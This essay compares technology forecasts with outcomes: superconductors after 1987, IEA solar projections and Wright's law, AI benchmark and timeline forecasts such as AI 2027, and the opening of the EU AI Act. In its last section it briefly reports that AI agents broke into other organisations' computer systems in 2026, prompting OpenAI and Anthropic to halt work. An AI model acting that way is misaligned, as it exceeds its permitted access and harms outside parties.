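The jump also crossed a practical threshold. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, boils at 77 K, so cheap liquid nitrogen can cool YBCO. The older superconductors needed liquid helium, at about 4 K. An ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 K needs at least

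(300 − T)/T

joules of work to remove one joule of heat at temperature T. That is 70 joules at 4.2 K but only 2.9 at 77 K, about 24 times less.

### What people expected in 1987

On 18 March 1987, the American Physical Society held a hastily arranged session in New York on the new materials. About 2,000 physicists came, and the talks went on until after three in the morning. Speakers and journalists looked forward to power lines that wasted no energy, levitating trains and faster computers. In July, President Ronald Reagan told a conference in Washington that the discoveries had brought the country to the threshold of a new age and announced an eleven-point initiative to help American companies exploit them.

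The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published two reports on high-temperature superconductors. The first, in 1988, was largely about whether American firms would lose the commercial race to Japan. The second, in 1990, gave more weight to the research still needed before the materials could be used in most products.

The President had an initiative within months of the discovery, whereas the army took years to adopt the aeroplane. But the officials were preparing for an industry that did not develop. Like the physicists, they were right that the materials worked but mostly wrong about how soon and how much the materials would matter.

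### Why the effects stayed small

A useful superconducting wire must be long, flexible and affordable, and must carry a large current, often in a strong magnetic field. The 1987 discovery raised the temperature at which superconductivity occurs but improved none of these properties.

YBCO is a brittle ceramic, so manufacturers cannot draw it into wire as they do with niobium–titanium, the standard older alloy. An ordinary piece of YBCO also consists of many small crystals, and current flows poorly between crystals that point in different directions. A misalignment of about ten degrees can reduce the current about tenfold. After many years of work, engineers solved these problems by growing a very thin film of YBCO, with its crystals aligned, on a long metal tape. The tape is still much more expensive than copper.

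A magnetic field enters YBCO as thin threads, and at 77 K these threads move easily, which brings back resistance. A magnet maker who wants a strong field therefore has to cool the material far below the temperature at which it first superconducts, and gives up much of the saving on refrigeration.

Even a perfect superconducting wire would have had a limited market. The American electricity grid loses only about a twentieth of its power in delivery, so superconducting lines could save no more than that, and the cost of cooling them would offset some of the savings. Copper works well enough for most purposes. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the largest market for superconductors, the older alloys already worked well. According to Chemical Processing's *AI accelerates search for higher temperature superconductors*, the superconducting wires in MRI scanners are still cooled with liquid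 helium.

The rapid progress in temperature did not last either. AI Impacts finds that the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year with the 1987 compound. The record at ordinary pressure reached about 133 K in 1993 and stayed there for more than thirty years, until the advance described in Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Some materials superconduct at higher temperatures, but only under more than a million times atmospheric pressure. A straight line through the ordinary-pressure records of 1987 and 1993 would have reached room temperature in about 2017. People still hoped for a sudden breakthrough, and in 2023 a South Korean group caused great excitement by announcing a room-temperature superconductor, but other laboratories could not confirm it.

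In 2026, YBCO and related materials carry current into the cold magnets of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, are used in short power cables in a few cities, and help research magnets reach fields that niobium alloys cannot. Their most ambitious use is in fusion reactors that hold a hot gas in place with magnets. For reactors of a given design, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises roughly with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field allows about 16 times the power. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, tested a large magnet made of YBCO-type tape at 20 tesla in 2021 and is building an experimental reactor, SPARC, with such magnets. The older superconductor in ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, is designed for about 12 tesla.

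SPARC's magnets are meant to run at about 20 K, colder than the record critical temperature of 23 K that stood before 1986. The designers chose the tape because a superconductor far below its critical temperature can withstand a much stronger magnetic field, not because it can be cooled with liquid nitrogen. No fusion reactor sells electricity yet. The jump of 1987 may still prove very important, but for a reason that few people were talking about at the time.

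### Solar power against its forecasts

Solar photovoltaic (PV) panels, which turn sunlight directly into electricity, show that a smooth trend can have a sudden economic effect. The main obstacle to their use was price, and price is what improved, whereas the jump in superconductors was in a measure that was not holding buyers back. Solar panels have become more than a thousand times cheaper since their first commercial use in 1958, but for most of that time they were still too expensive for general use. Once their electricity cost about as much as electricity from coal and gas, a further modest fall in price opened a huge market.

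The best-known forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises at least 28 mostly wealthy governments. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* contains several scenarios. The central one in 2010, the New Policies Scenario, assumed that governments would carry out their announced plans. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* (2010) put total solar capacity at 15 gigawatts (GW) in 2008 and projected 57 GW for 2015, 110 GW for 2020 and 197 GW for 2025. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, but a solar plant reaches its rated output only in strong sun.

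The world had 67 GW of solar capacity by the end of 2011, so it passed the figure for 2015 about a year after the book appeared. pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* gives 67 GW as the starting point of the 2012 edition's forecast, which expected just over 600 GW in 2035. That is an average increase of 22 GW a year, less than the roughly 30 GW the world installed in 2011 alone.

| IEA publication | What it expected | What happened |
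|---|---|---|
| *Outlook*, 2010 | about 80 GW in total by 2017 | about 400 GW |
| *Outlook*, 2010 | 197 GW in total by 2025 | 2,400 to nearly 3,000 GW |
| *Outlook*, 2012 | 846 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2035 | about 2,800 in 2025 |
| *Outlook*, 2018 | additions falling to about 90 GW a year by 2035 | 511 to 698 GW added in 2025 |
| *Renewables 2020* | about 130 GW added each year, 2023–2025 | 511 to 698 GW added in 2025 |

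The first row is an interpolation between the agency's figures for 2015 and 2020. According to DW, the same edition implied 85 GW for 2017, which was 315 GW below the true total. The figures for 2018 come from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

Organisations disagree about how much solar capacity exists. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted around 2.4 terawatts (2,400 GW) at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) gives the IEA's figure as about 2.8 terawatts. The highest count, close to 3 terawatts, comes from *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) by IEA-PVPS, a research programme linked to the IEA, which estimates more capacity in China than the official figure. The gap between the lowest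 and highest counts is larger than the entire capacity that the 2010 edition projected for 2025. By any of these counts, that projection was too low by a factor of at least 12.

Capacity overstates solar's contribution because panels produce nothing at night. In 2025, about 2,800 GW of solar capacity generated 2,800 terawatt-hours, equivalent to running at full power for 1,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. That was still over 8 percent of the world's electricity, and pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports the IEA's finding that no source had ever grown by so much in a year, except in rebounds after economic shocks. For the first time, solar was also the largest contributor to growth in total energy supply, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

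### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell as a factory made more of them. Wright's law, in its general form, is that each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made, reduces the cost of a unit by the same fraction. If the fraction is r, and production has doubled n times, the new cost is

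C = C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose a panel costs $1.00 per watt when manufacturers have made 100 GW, and r is 20 percent. The cost is then $0.80 at 200 GW, $0.64 at 400 GW and about $0.51 at 800 GW. Each step saves less money and needs twice as much production as the one before. If production grows exponentially, the doublings occur at regular intervals, and the cost falls by a steady percentage each year.

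The cost of solar panels has historically fallen 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, according to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook*. The next table applies these rates to three paths, using installed capacity as a stand-in for cumulative production.

| Path | Doublings | Cost left at 20% per doubling | Cost left at 25% per doubling |
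|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GW in 2008 to 2,800 GW in 2025 (actual) | 7.5 | 19% | 11% |
| 15 GW in 2008 to 197 GW in 2025 (IEA, 2010) | 3.7 | 44% | 34% |
| 400 GW in 2017, then 100 GW a year for 20 years | 2.6 | 56% | 48% |

A forecaster who underestimates the number of panels will therefore also overestimate their cost, and the high cost estimate then seems to justify the low forecast.

Koomey used the law to find a contradiction in the agency's scenarios. Around 2018, the central scenario had annual installations staying near 100 GW for two decades, after years of rapid growth. Even then, the cost would fall by about half (last row of the table). Koomey asked why sales would not grow as the product became so much cheaper. He also noticed that policy seemed to drive nearly everything in the scenarios, and argued that if policy had caused the earlier growth, keeping the same policies should let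 that growth continue.

His argument is persuasive against projections that flattened immediately in edition after edition, but it does not prove that growth must continue. Panels in one region all produce most at midday, so each additional panel there earns less unless storage or new demand absorbs the power. Koomey suspected that the model contained some limit of this kind, but he objected that nothing in the data showed it taking effect so early.

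### Why the models missed the fall in cost

Like the IEA, researchers who advise on climate policy underestimated the progress of solar power. They use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate in one calculation. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from nine modelling teams. The average projected fall in the cost of a solar system was 2.6 percent a year, and the largest was under 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

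Over ten years, a fall of 2.6 percent a year reduces the cost by 23 percent and a fall of 6 percent a year reduces it by 46 percent, but a fall of 15 percent a year reduces it by 80 percent. By 2020 a solar system cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied.

Many of these models already contained Wright's law, and their errors came from the limits that modellers placed on it. In such a model, cheaper panels lead to more installations, which make panels cheaper again. Many of the models also calculate the best path by assuming perfect foresight of future costs, so without limits they could project solar plants being built faster than is possible in practice. Modellers therefore restricted how fast solar could spread and set a floor below which its cost could not fall. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for such floors, and real prices had already fallen below several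 of them. Both limits push projections towards less solar at a higher price.

Way and colleagues leave out the floors and add a range of error based on how irregular past progress has been. Researchers had earlier tested the method on 50 technologies. They made about 6,000 forecasts from various past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the data available at each date. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

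This is much better evidence than most forecasting methods can offer, but it has limits. The solar tests used the number of panels actually installed, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. Wright's law can turn a deployment forecast into a cost forecast, but the result depends on getting deployment right. It also helps only with technologies that are improving. Way and colleagues note that most technologies show no lasting fall in cost, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 who expected the cost of reactors to fall as solar's did would have been badly wrong.

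The law would not have predicted the full fall in solar costs either. Capacity grew from about 40 GW in 2010 to a little over 700 GW in 2020, which is 4.2 doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20 to 25 percent, the total fall would have been 61 to 70 percent. The actual fall was 80 percent, so the law would still have been far closer than the models, which projected an average fall of 23 percent.

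Simple extrapolation would have given a forecast that was too high instead. Way and colleagues report that solar energy grew by an average of 44 percent a year over three decades. Growth at that rate from 15 GW in 2008 would have reached about 7,400 GW in 2025, more than twice the real total. The average includes years after 2010, so nobody had this exact rate at the time. An error of that size could ruin an investor, but it is much smaller than the agency's.

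### Whether a scenario is a forecast

The IEA says in its defence that its scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead and do not predict which policies governments will adopt. Nobuo Tanaka, then its executive director, wrote in the 2010 edition that the agency did no more than "take governments at their word". He expected more policies to follow but had not tried to guess them. A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) summed up the reply he had received as "it's not a forecast".

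This is partly fair. IEA-PVPS estimates that China had about 1,464 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, roughly half the world total. In 2010 no government had announced anything of that size, and an agency that assumed such a Chinese programme would have been hard to take seriously.

But unexpected policies probably don't explain the error, because the agency's projection was far too low even in its scenario for much stronger policies. In the 2010 edition's 450 Scenario, governments did enough to have an even chance of keeping global warming to 2 °C. It projected 138 GW of solar for 2020, compared with 101 GW in the scenario with no new policies. The world reached more than 700 GW that year without adopting most of the 450 Scenario's measures, and by about 2021 it had passed the 748 GW that the scenario projected for 2035.

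The agency also publishes figures that it calls forecasts. In its *Renewables 2020* report, published in November 2020, it forecast that the world would add about 130 GW of solar a year from 2023 to 2025, according to pv magazine's *World could add more than 900 GW of solar by 2025* (2020). The agency counted 605 GW added in 2025. The 900 GW in the headline was what the world might add by 2025 with better policies. By the lowest count, the world added 963 GW in 2024 and 2025 alone.

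The IEA's forecasts were also consistently too low. If forecasters use all the information they have, their next revision should be as likely to go down as up, but the IEA kept revising upwards. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) found that the IEA's forecast of renewable additions for 2021 had risen by nearly 40 percent in a year. A later Carbon Brief analysis, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, describes an even larger change. Anyone who had noticed the pattern could have improved on the forecasts by raising them.

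Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, of LUT University in Finland, compared every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 with later results. In a column for pv magazine, they report that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. The three argue for a fully renewable energy system and want the agency to publish more ambitious scenarios, but the numbers support their finding. Total demand changes slowly, so a method that assumes gradual change predicts it well, but the same assumption fails for a technology that doubles every two or three years.

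The defence therefore correctly describes the scenarios' purpose but explains only part of the error. The rest came from how the agency expected solar power to develop under any policy, and governments and investors who used the central scenario as a baseline inherited that mistake.

The agency's recent forecasts are much higher, but they still show annual additions staying nearly flat. Its *Renewables 2025* report expected additions to fall from almost 600 GW in 2025 to just over 500 GW in 2026, and its 2025 *Outlook* has about 540 GW a year by 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This time there is some evidence for a slowdown. IEA-PVPS reports that the market grew by 93 percent in 2023, about 30 percent in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025. The agency may now be roughly right, since every successful technology stops growing exponentially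 at some point, but its forecasting record is a reason to want better evidence than three years of slowing growth.

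## Forecasts of AI progress against results

AI forecasts can be checked sooner than solar forecasts, which took years to go visibly wrong. Researchers measure AI systems mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, so anyone can compare a prediction with the next year's best score. Since 2021, several groups have collected such predictions in writing before the results came in. Unlike collections of failed predictions, these records also include the correct ones. They contain errors in both directions, the largest of which were underestimates of test scores and revenue. The forecasts that most overestimated progress were about how soon AI would take over programming and AI research.

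### Competition mathematics, 2021–2026

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four summers. One was MATH, a set of contest problems his group had compiled. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9 percent of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that Google's Minerva system had reached 50.3 percent by then. The forecasters had predicted a score just over 50 percent for 2025, three years later. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high, and someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because the problems were so far beyond AI's abilities.

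Google released the score on 30 June, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the best score was still about 7 percent, so the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. The size of an error on a single date can therefore depend heavily on luck. A forecast for a later date is a better test. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a special interest in AI, to predict the score for 2026. They put the chance of a score above 50 percent by then at only about one in four.

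Forecasters also underestimated AI's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They expected 57 percent, and the result was about 68 percent. But AI improved more slowly than they expected at recognising pictures altered to fool it.

Forecasters did better the following year, after seeing how fast scores could move. The best score on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6 percent. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places that result close to the middle of the range he had published a year earlier. The median forecast for Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a question on a public forecasting website, was slightly too high at 76.3 percent.

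The largest collection of forecasts from this period comes from a tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on AI and other global risks, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting on general questions. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The next table shows the probability each group gave to what happened with AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

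| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, solving all but the hardest of the six problems. A year later, several systems got full marks.

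The same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so these results are closer to one big surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the odds against all four at about 32,000 to one. Part of the surprise arose because some forecasters had not heard about recent progress. Steinhardt notes that in the first round the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance to a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024, although Minerva reached 50 percent at about the time they were answering.

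The same people overestimated clean hydrogen and carbon-capture machines, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters on the resolved questions also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly.

### One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published their median forecasts in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

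| Measure | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
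| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts are much better than those of 2021. The FrontierMath forecast looks remarkably accurate, but it was easier to make than it appears in the table, because around the time of the survey OpenAI announced that its o3 model had already scored 24 percent.

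The clearest overestimate among the benchmarks was the forecast of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling and doubted that faulty problems explained it. OpenAI later published an audit, in February 2026, of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that had not seen the expected answers could therefore hardly have scored much above 84 percent, so the forecast may have been higher than the benchmark allowed.

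The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the group was convinced that AI would soon be very important. Many forecasters reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year. It grew about 4.8 times, from roughly $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. (The $4.7 billion in the table was based on an OpenAI figure from August, which also lowered the forecasts.) The group gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make a biological or similar weapon, but OpenAI did raise it. But the group overestimated how much the public would worry.

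In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. For its "hard" category, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

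A reader commented under that article that the category had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five solved problems and 14 percent means about two. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total. The median expert's forecast was too low by about three problems. That is still a real error, because the panel was predicting the score for the whole of 2026 and GPT-5.2 had passed the prediction before the year had properly begun. But it is weak evidence about how fast programming ability was growing.

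Time horizons are a smoother measure of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time. A stricter version requires success 80 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded a forecast that the 80 percent horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. By May it had reached 3.1 hours. If it kept doubling about every 131 days, the rate METR estimated in January, it would reach about ten hours by the end of the year, about three times the forecast.

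Forecasts about less tidy tasks have had more mixed results. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance of doing each of five harder ones. Its post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored these forecasts in August. AI had clearly done two of the likelier five. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might, and it had solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a trashy but saleable visual novel. Nobody had seen an AI organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder five, AI was nowhere near organising a wedding, but it had perhaps achieved one, a publishable mathematics paper. It had proved more than a dozen open results, though it might not have been able to write them up.

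The count does not establish the author's conclusion that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. If the predicted probabilities were exactly right, the expected result by December would be four of the first five tasks and one of the second five. The total of three or four by mid-August fits that well. The author also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

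The annual State of AI Report has graded its own predictions for longer than most. It rates 33 of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These totals depend heavily on how bold the predictions were, and they do not show whether AI moved faster or slower than predicted.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that ran ahead

AI 2027 is the best-known detailed forecast that predicted faster AI progress than has occurred so far. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story. In the story, AI takes over all programming at a leading company in early 2027. Research by AI systems then leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by the end of that year.

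*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 story with actual events and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the story takes about 18 months, and the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. AI Futures Project expected the takeoff somewhat later still, because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow.

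The overall figure of 65 percent combines widely varying results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. On SWE-bench Verified, the group had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5. Faulty problems may explain part of this miss too. METR's 80 percent time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's originally published curve, which contained an error. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent instead of 65, mostly because seven of them were about computing power, where the forecasts did well.

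In August 2026 the group graded itself again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, summarized as about 75. The higher grade does not necessarily mean that AI was speeding up, because the group had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and this alone would raise the average. The new grading also found clear misses in the story's events. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the story predicted would happen by mid-2026, and the leading American companies had not secured themselves as well as the story describes. The worst numerical error was about how much the public would care, the same error that the 421 forecasters made.

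AI 2027 also describes faster progress than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland, one of them, says his own median date for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030, not 2027. The story described a plausible fast path, so it would be unfair to score it as their best guess.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI matching human abilities would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four too open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind the leading ones. Forecasters on Metaculus have pushed back their date for the first "weakly general" AI. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but by changing it they conceded that their earlier date was probably too soon.

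The strongest criticism concerns what all these numbers measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the tasks AI completes in real research are far shorter than METR's chart or AI 2027 would suggest. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. He reports that OpenAI's internal task length at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast implied.

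This is a serious objection to using benchmarks to forecast what AI will do for a business, but a weaker argument that AI itself has slowed down. Staff who trust a better system tend to give it harder and vaguer jobs, which can keep its success rate flat while its abilities grow. Four months of data from two companies are not enough to tell whether AI progress slowed or the jobs got harder.

Other evidence points to a faster pace. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make research at the leading company in its scenario 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, METR reported in a heavily redacted study that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a magazine's account. If the estimate is right and measures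 the same thing as the AI 2027 figure, one of the scenario's most important predictions was on time.

### Whether AI progress has jumped

AI Impacts' method for sizing the jumps in explosives and missiles can also help to show whether AI itself has leapt forward.

Among earlier advances, the obvious candidate for a large jump is AlexNet, a program that won a 2012 contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its success led much of the field to turn to neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet brought it down to 16.4 percent. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that 9.4-point gain would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of trend. AI Impacts likewise found it only a few years ahead. The size of the lead is uncertain because only two earlier contests define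 the trend.

Chess has a much longer record. AI Impacts found that the ratings of the best programs rose smoothly over decades. This steady improvement passed the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat him, though the public saw a more dramatic change.

The same method can measure recent advances. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 50 percent time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the previous record in two months. A doubling normally took 131 days, so this one put AI about 70 days ahead of the trend.

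Lee points out that even this may not be real. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving too few to show where it would fail. The low end would mean no advance, while the high end would mean the record rose elevenfold. That is about three and a half doublings, or 15 months of progress in two months, which would put AI 13 months ahead. Even a 13-month lead is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

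That verdict is only partly reassuring, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. At one doubling every 131 days, ten years of progress is about 28 doublings, so a single model would have to multiply the length of tasks by 240 million to qualify. Measuring in years suits fields such as shipbuilding, where a century of progress might mean a ship a few times larger. In a field that moves as quickly as AI, a jump of only one year could matter more than most of the discontinuities on AI Impacts' list.

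METR's trend is also less certain than it looks when stated as a doubling time in days, because it depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR added some tasks and removed others. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, for the same models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, equivalent to growth of 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6. The revised set of tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for old versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent.

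Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which reduces the dependence on any one test. It does this by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast as before in the spring of 2024, and it has risen by about 15 points a year since then. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts the best score in August 2026 at 161.

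So the index began to rise faster, but it shows no clear jump. At the earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year, the progress made between April 2024 and August 2026 would have taken about four and a half years, which puts AI some two years ahead of the old trend. That progress came from many models, each a little better than the last. Grace remarks that what looks like a single leap is often a change in the rate of growth, and this describes AI since 2024.

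### Why a steady trend keeps surprising people

An index can rise steadily while the ability to do a particular task appears very quickly. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins the answer. An AI that gets each step right with probability q solves the problem with probability q²⁰.

| Each step right | Whole problem right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
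| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Hardly anyone notices when the AI's accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 90 percent, but a further rise to 99 percent takes it from failing most problems to solving four in five. Scores do not follow this formula exactly, because real problems vary in length and a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes. Still, the formula shows how a forecaster who looks only at a score near zero could conclude that the AI is not improving. A commenter on Steinhardt's first article pointed out that someone could have seen the danger by looking at other benchmarks. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier benchmark, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its introduction.

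According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the leading AI company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index. If the index rises 15 points a year and this relation holds, revenue will grow tenfold each year, and a forecaster who predicts the index correctly but expects revenue to triple will be far too low. The relation cannot hold for long, because within a few more years the company's revenue would exceed the size of the whole economy.

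Forecasters also have to estimate how much companies will spend on AI and how efficiently they will use the money. Ajeya Cotra estimated both in a 2020 report on when anyone could afford to train an AI able to transform the economy. A retrospective quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and according to the retrospective the real figure was 200 percent. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold gain in efficiency. Her estimate came mainly from the decline in computing needed to match AlexNet, by then an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings.

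Spending probably also explains part of the acceleration in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, because companies were putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up too much of the computing budget to keep expanding so quickly. The slowdown had apparently not come by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week.

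Finally, a benchmark can measure progress only between the point where models start to solve its problems and the point where they solve nearly all of them, and that interval has become short. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch AI had by then corrected the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but faulty problems could hardly explain so large a gap. A forecast that was a year off in its timing would therefore have missed the score by almost the whole scale.

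Researchers are running out of ways to replace such tests. In a newsletter of May 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argued that the designer of a new benchmark must now give up at least one of four things: using only text, keeping the tasks short, making them easy to grade, or having human experts do better than the AI. METR gave up two of these in its update of November 2026, which added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, one of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasts about such work are harder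 to score than forecasts about MATH, because someone first has to decide what counts as a good answer.

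## How governments and AI companies responded, 2022–2026

Lawmakers take longer than forecasters to correct a mistake, because they must negotiate new rules and then find people to enforce them. The European Union (EU) was halfway through writing a law on AI when the release of ChatGPT revealed how much the first draft had left out. Every stage of that law has a date, so it is a good case for measuring how long a government takes to respond. Companies can act faster than legislatures. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work after their AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had broken into other organisations' systems.

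### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to its use. A company selling a system for screening job applicants would have strict duties, while one selling a spam filter would have hardly any. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which one company trains and thousands of others build into many kinds of products. OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-3, ten months earlier.

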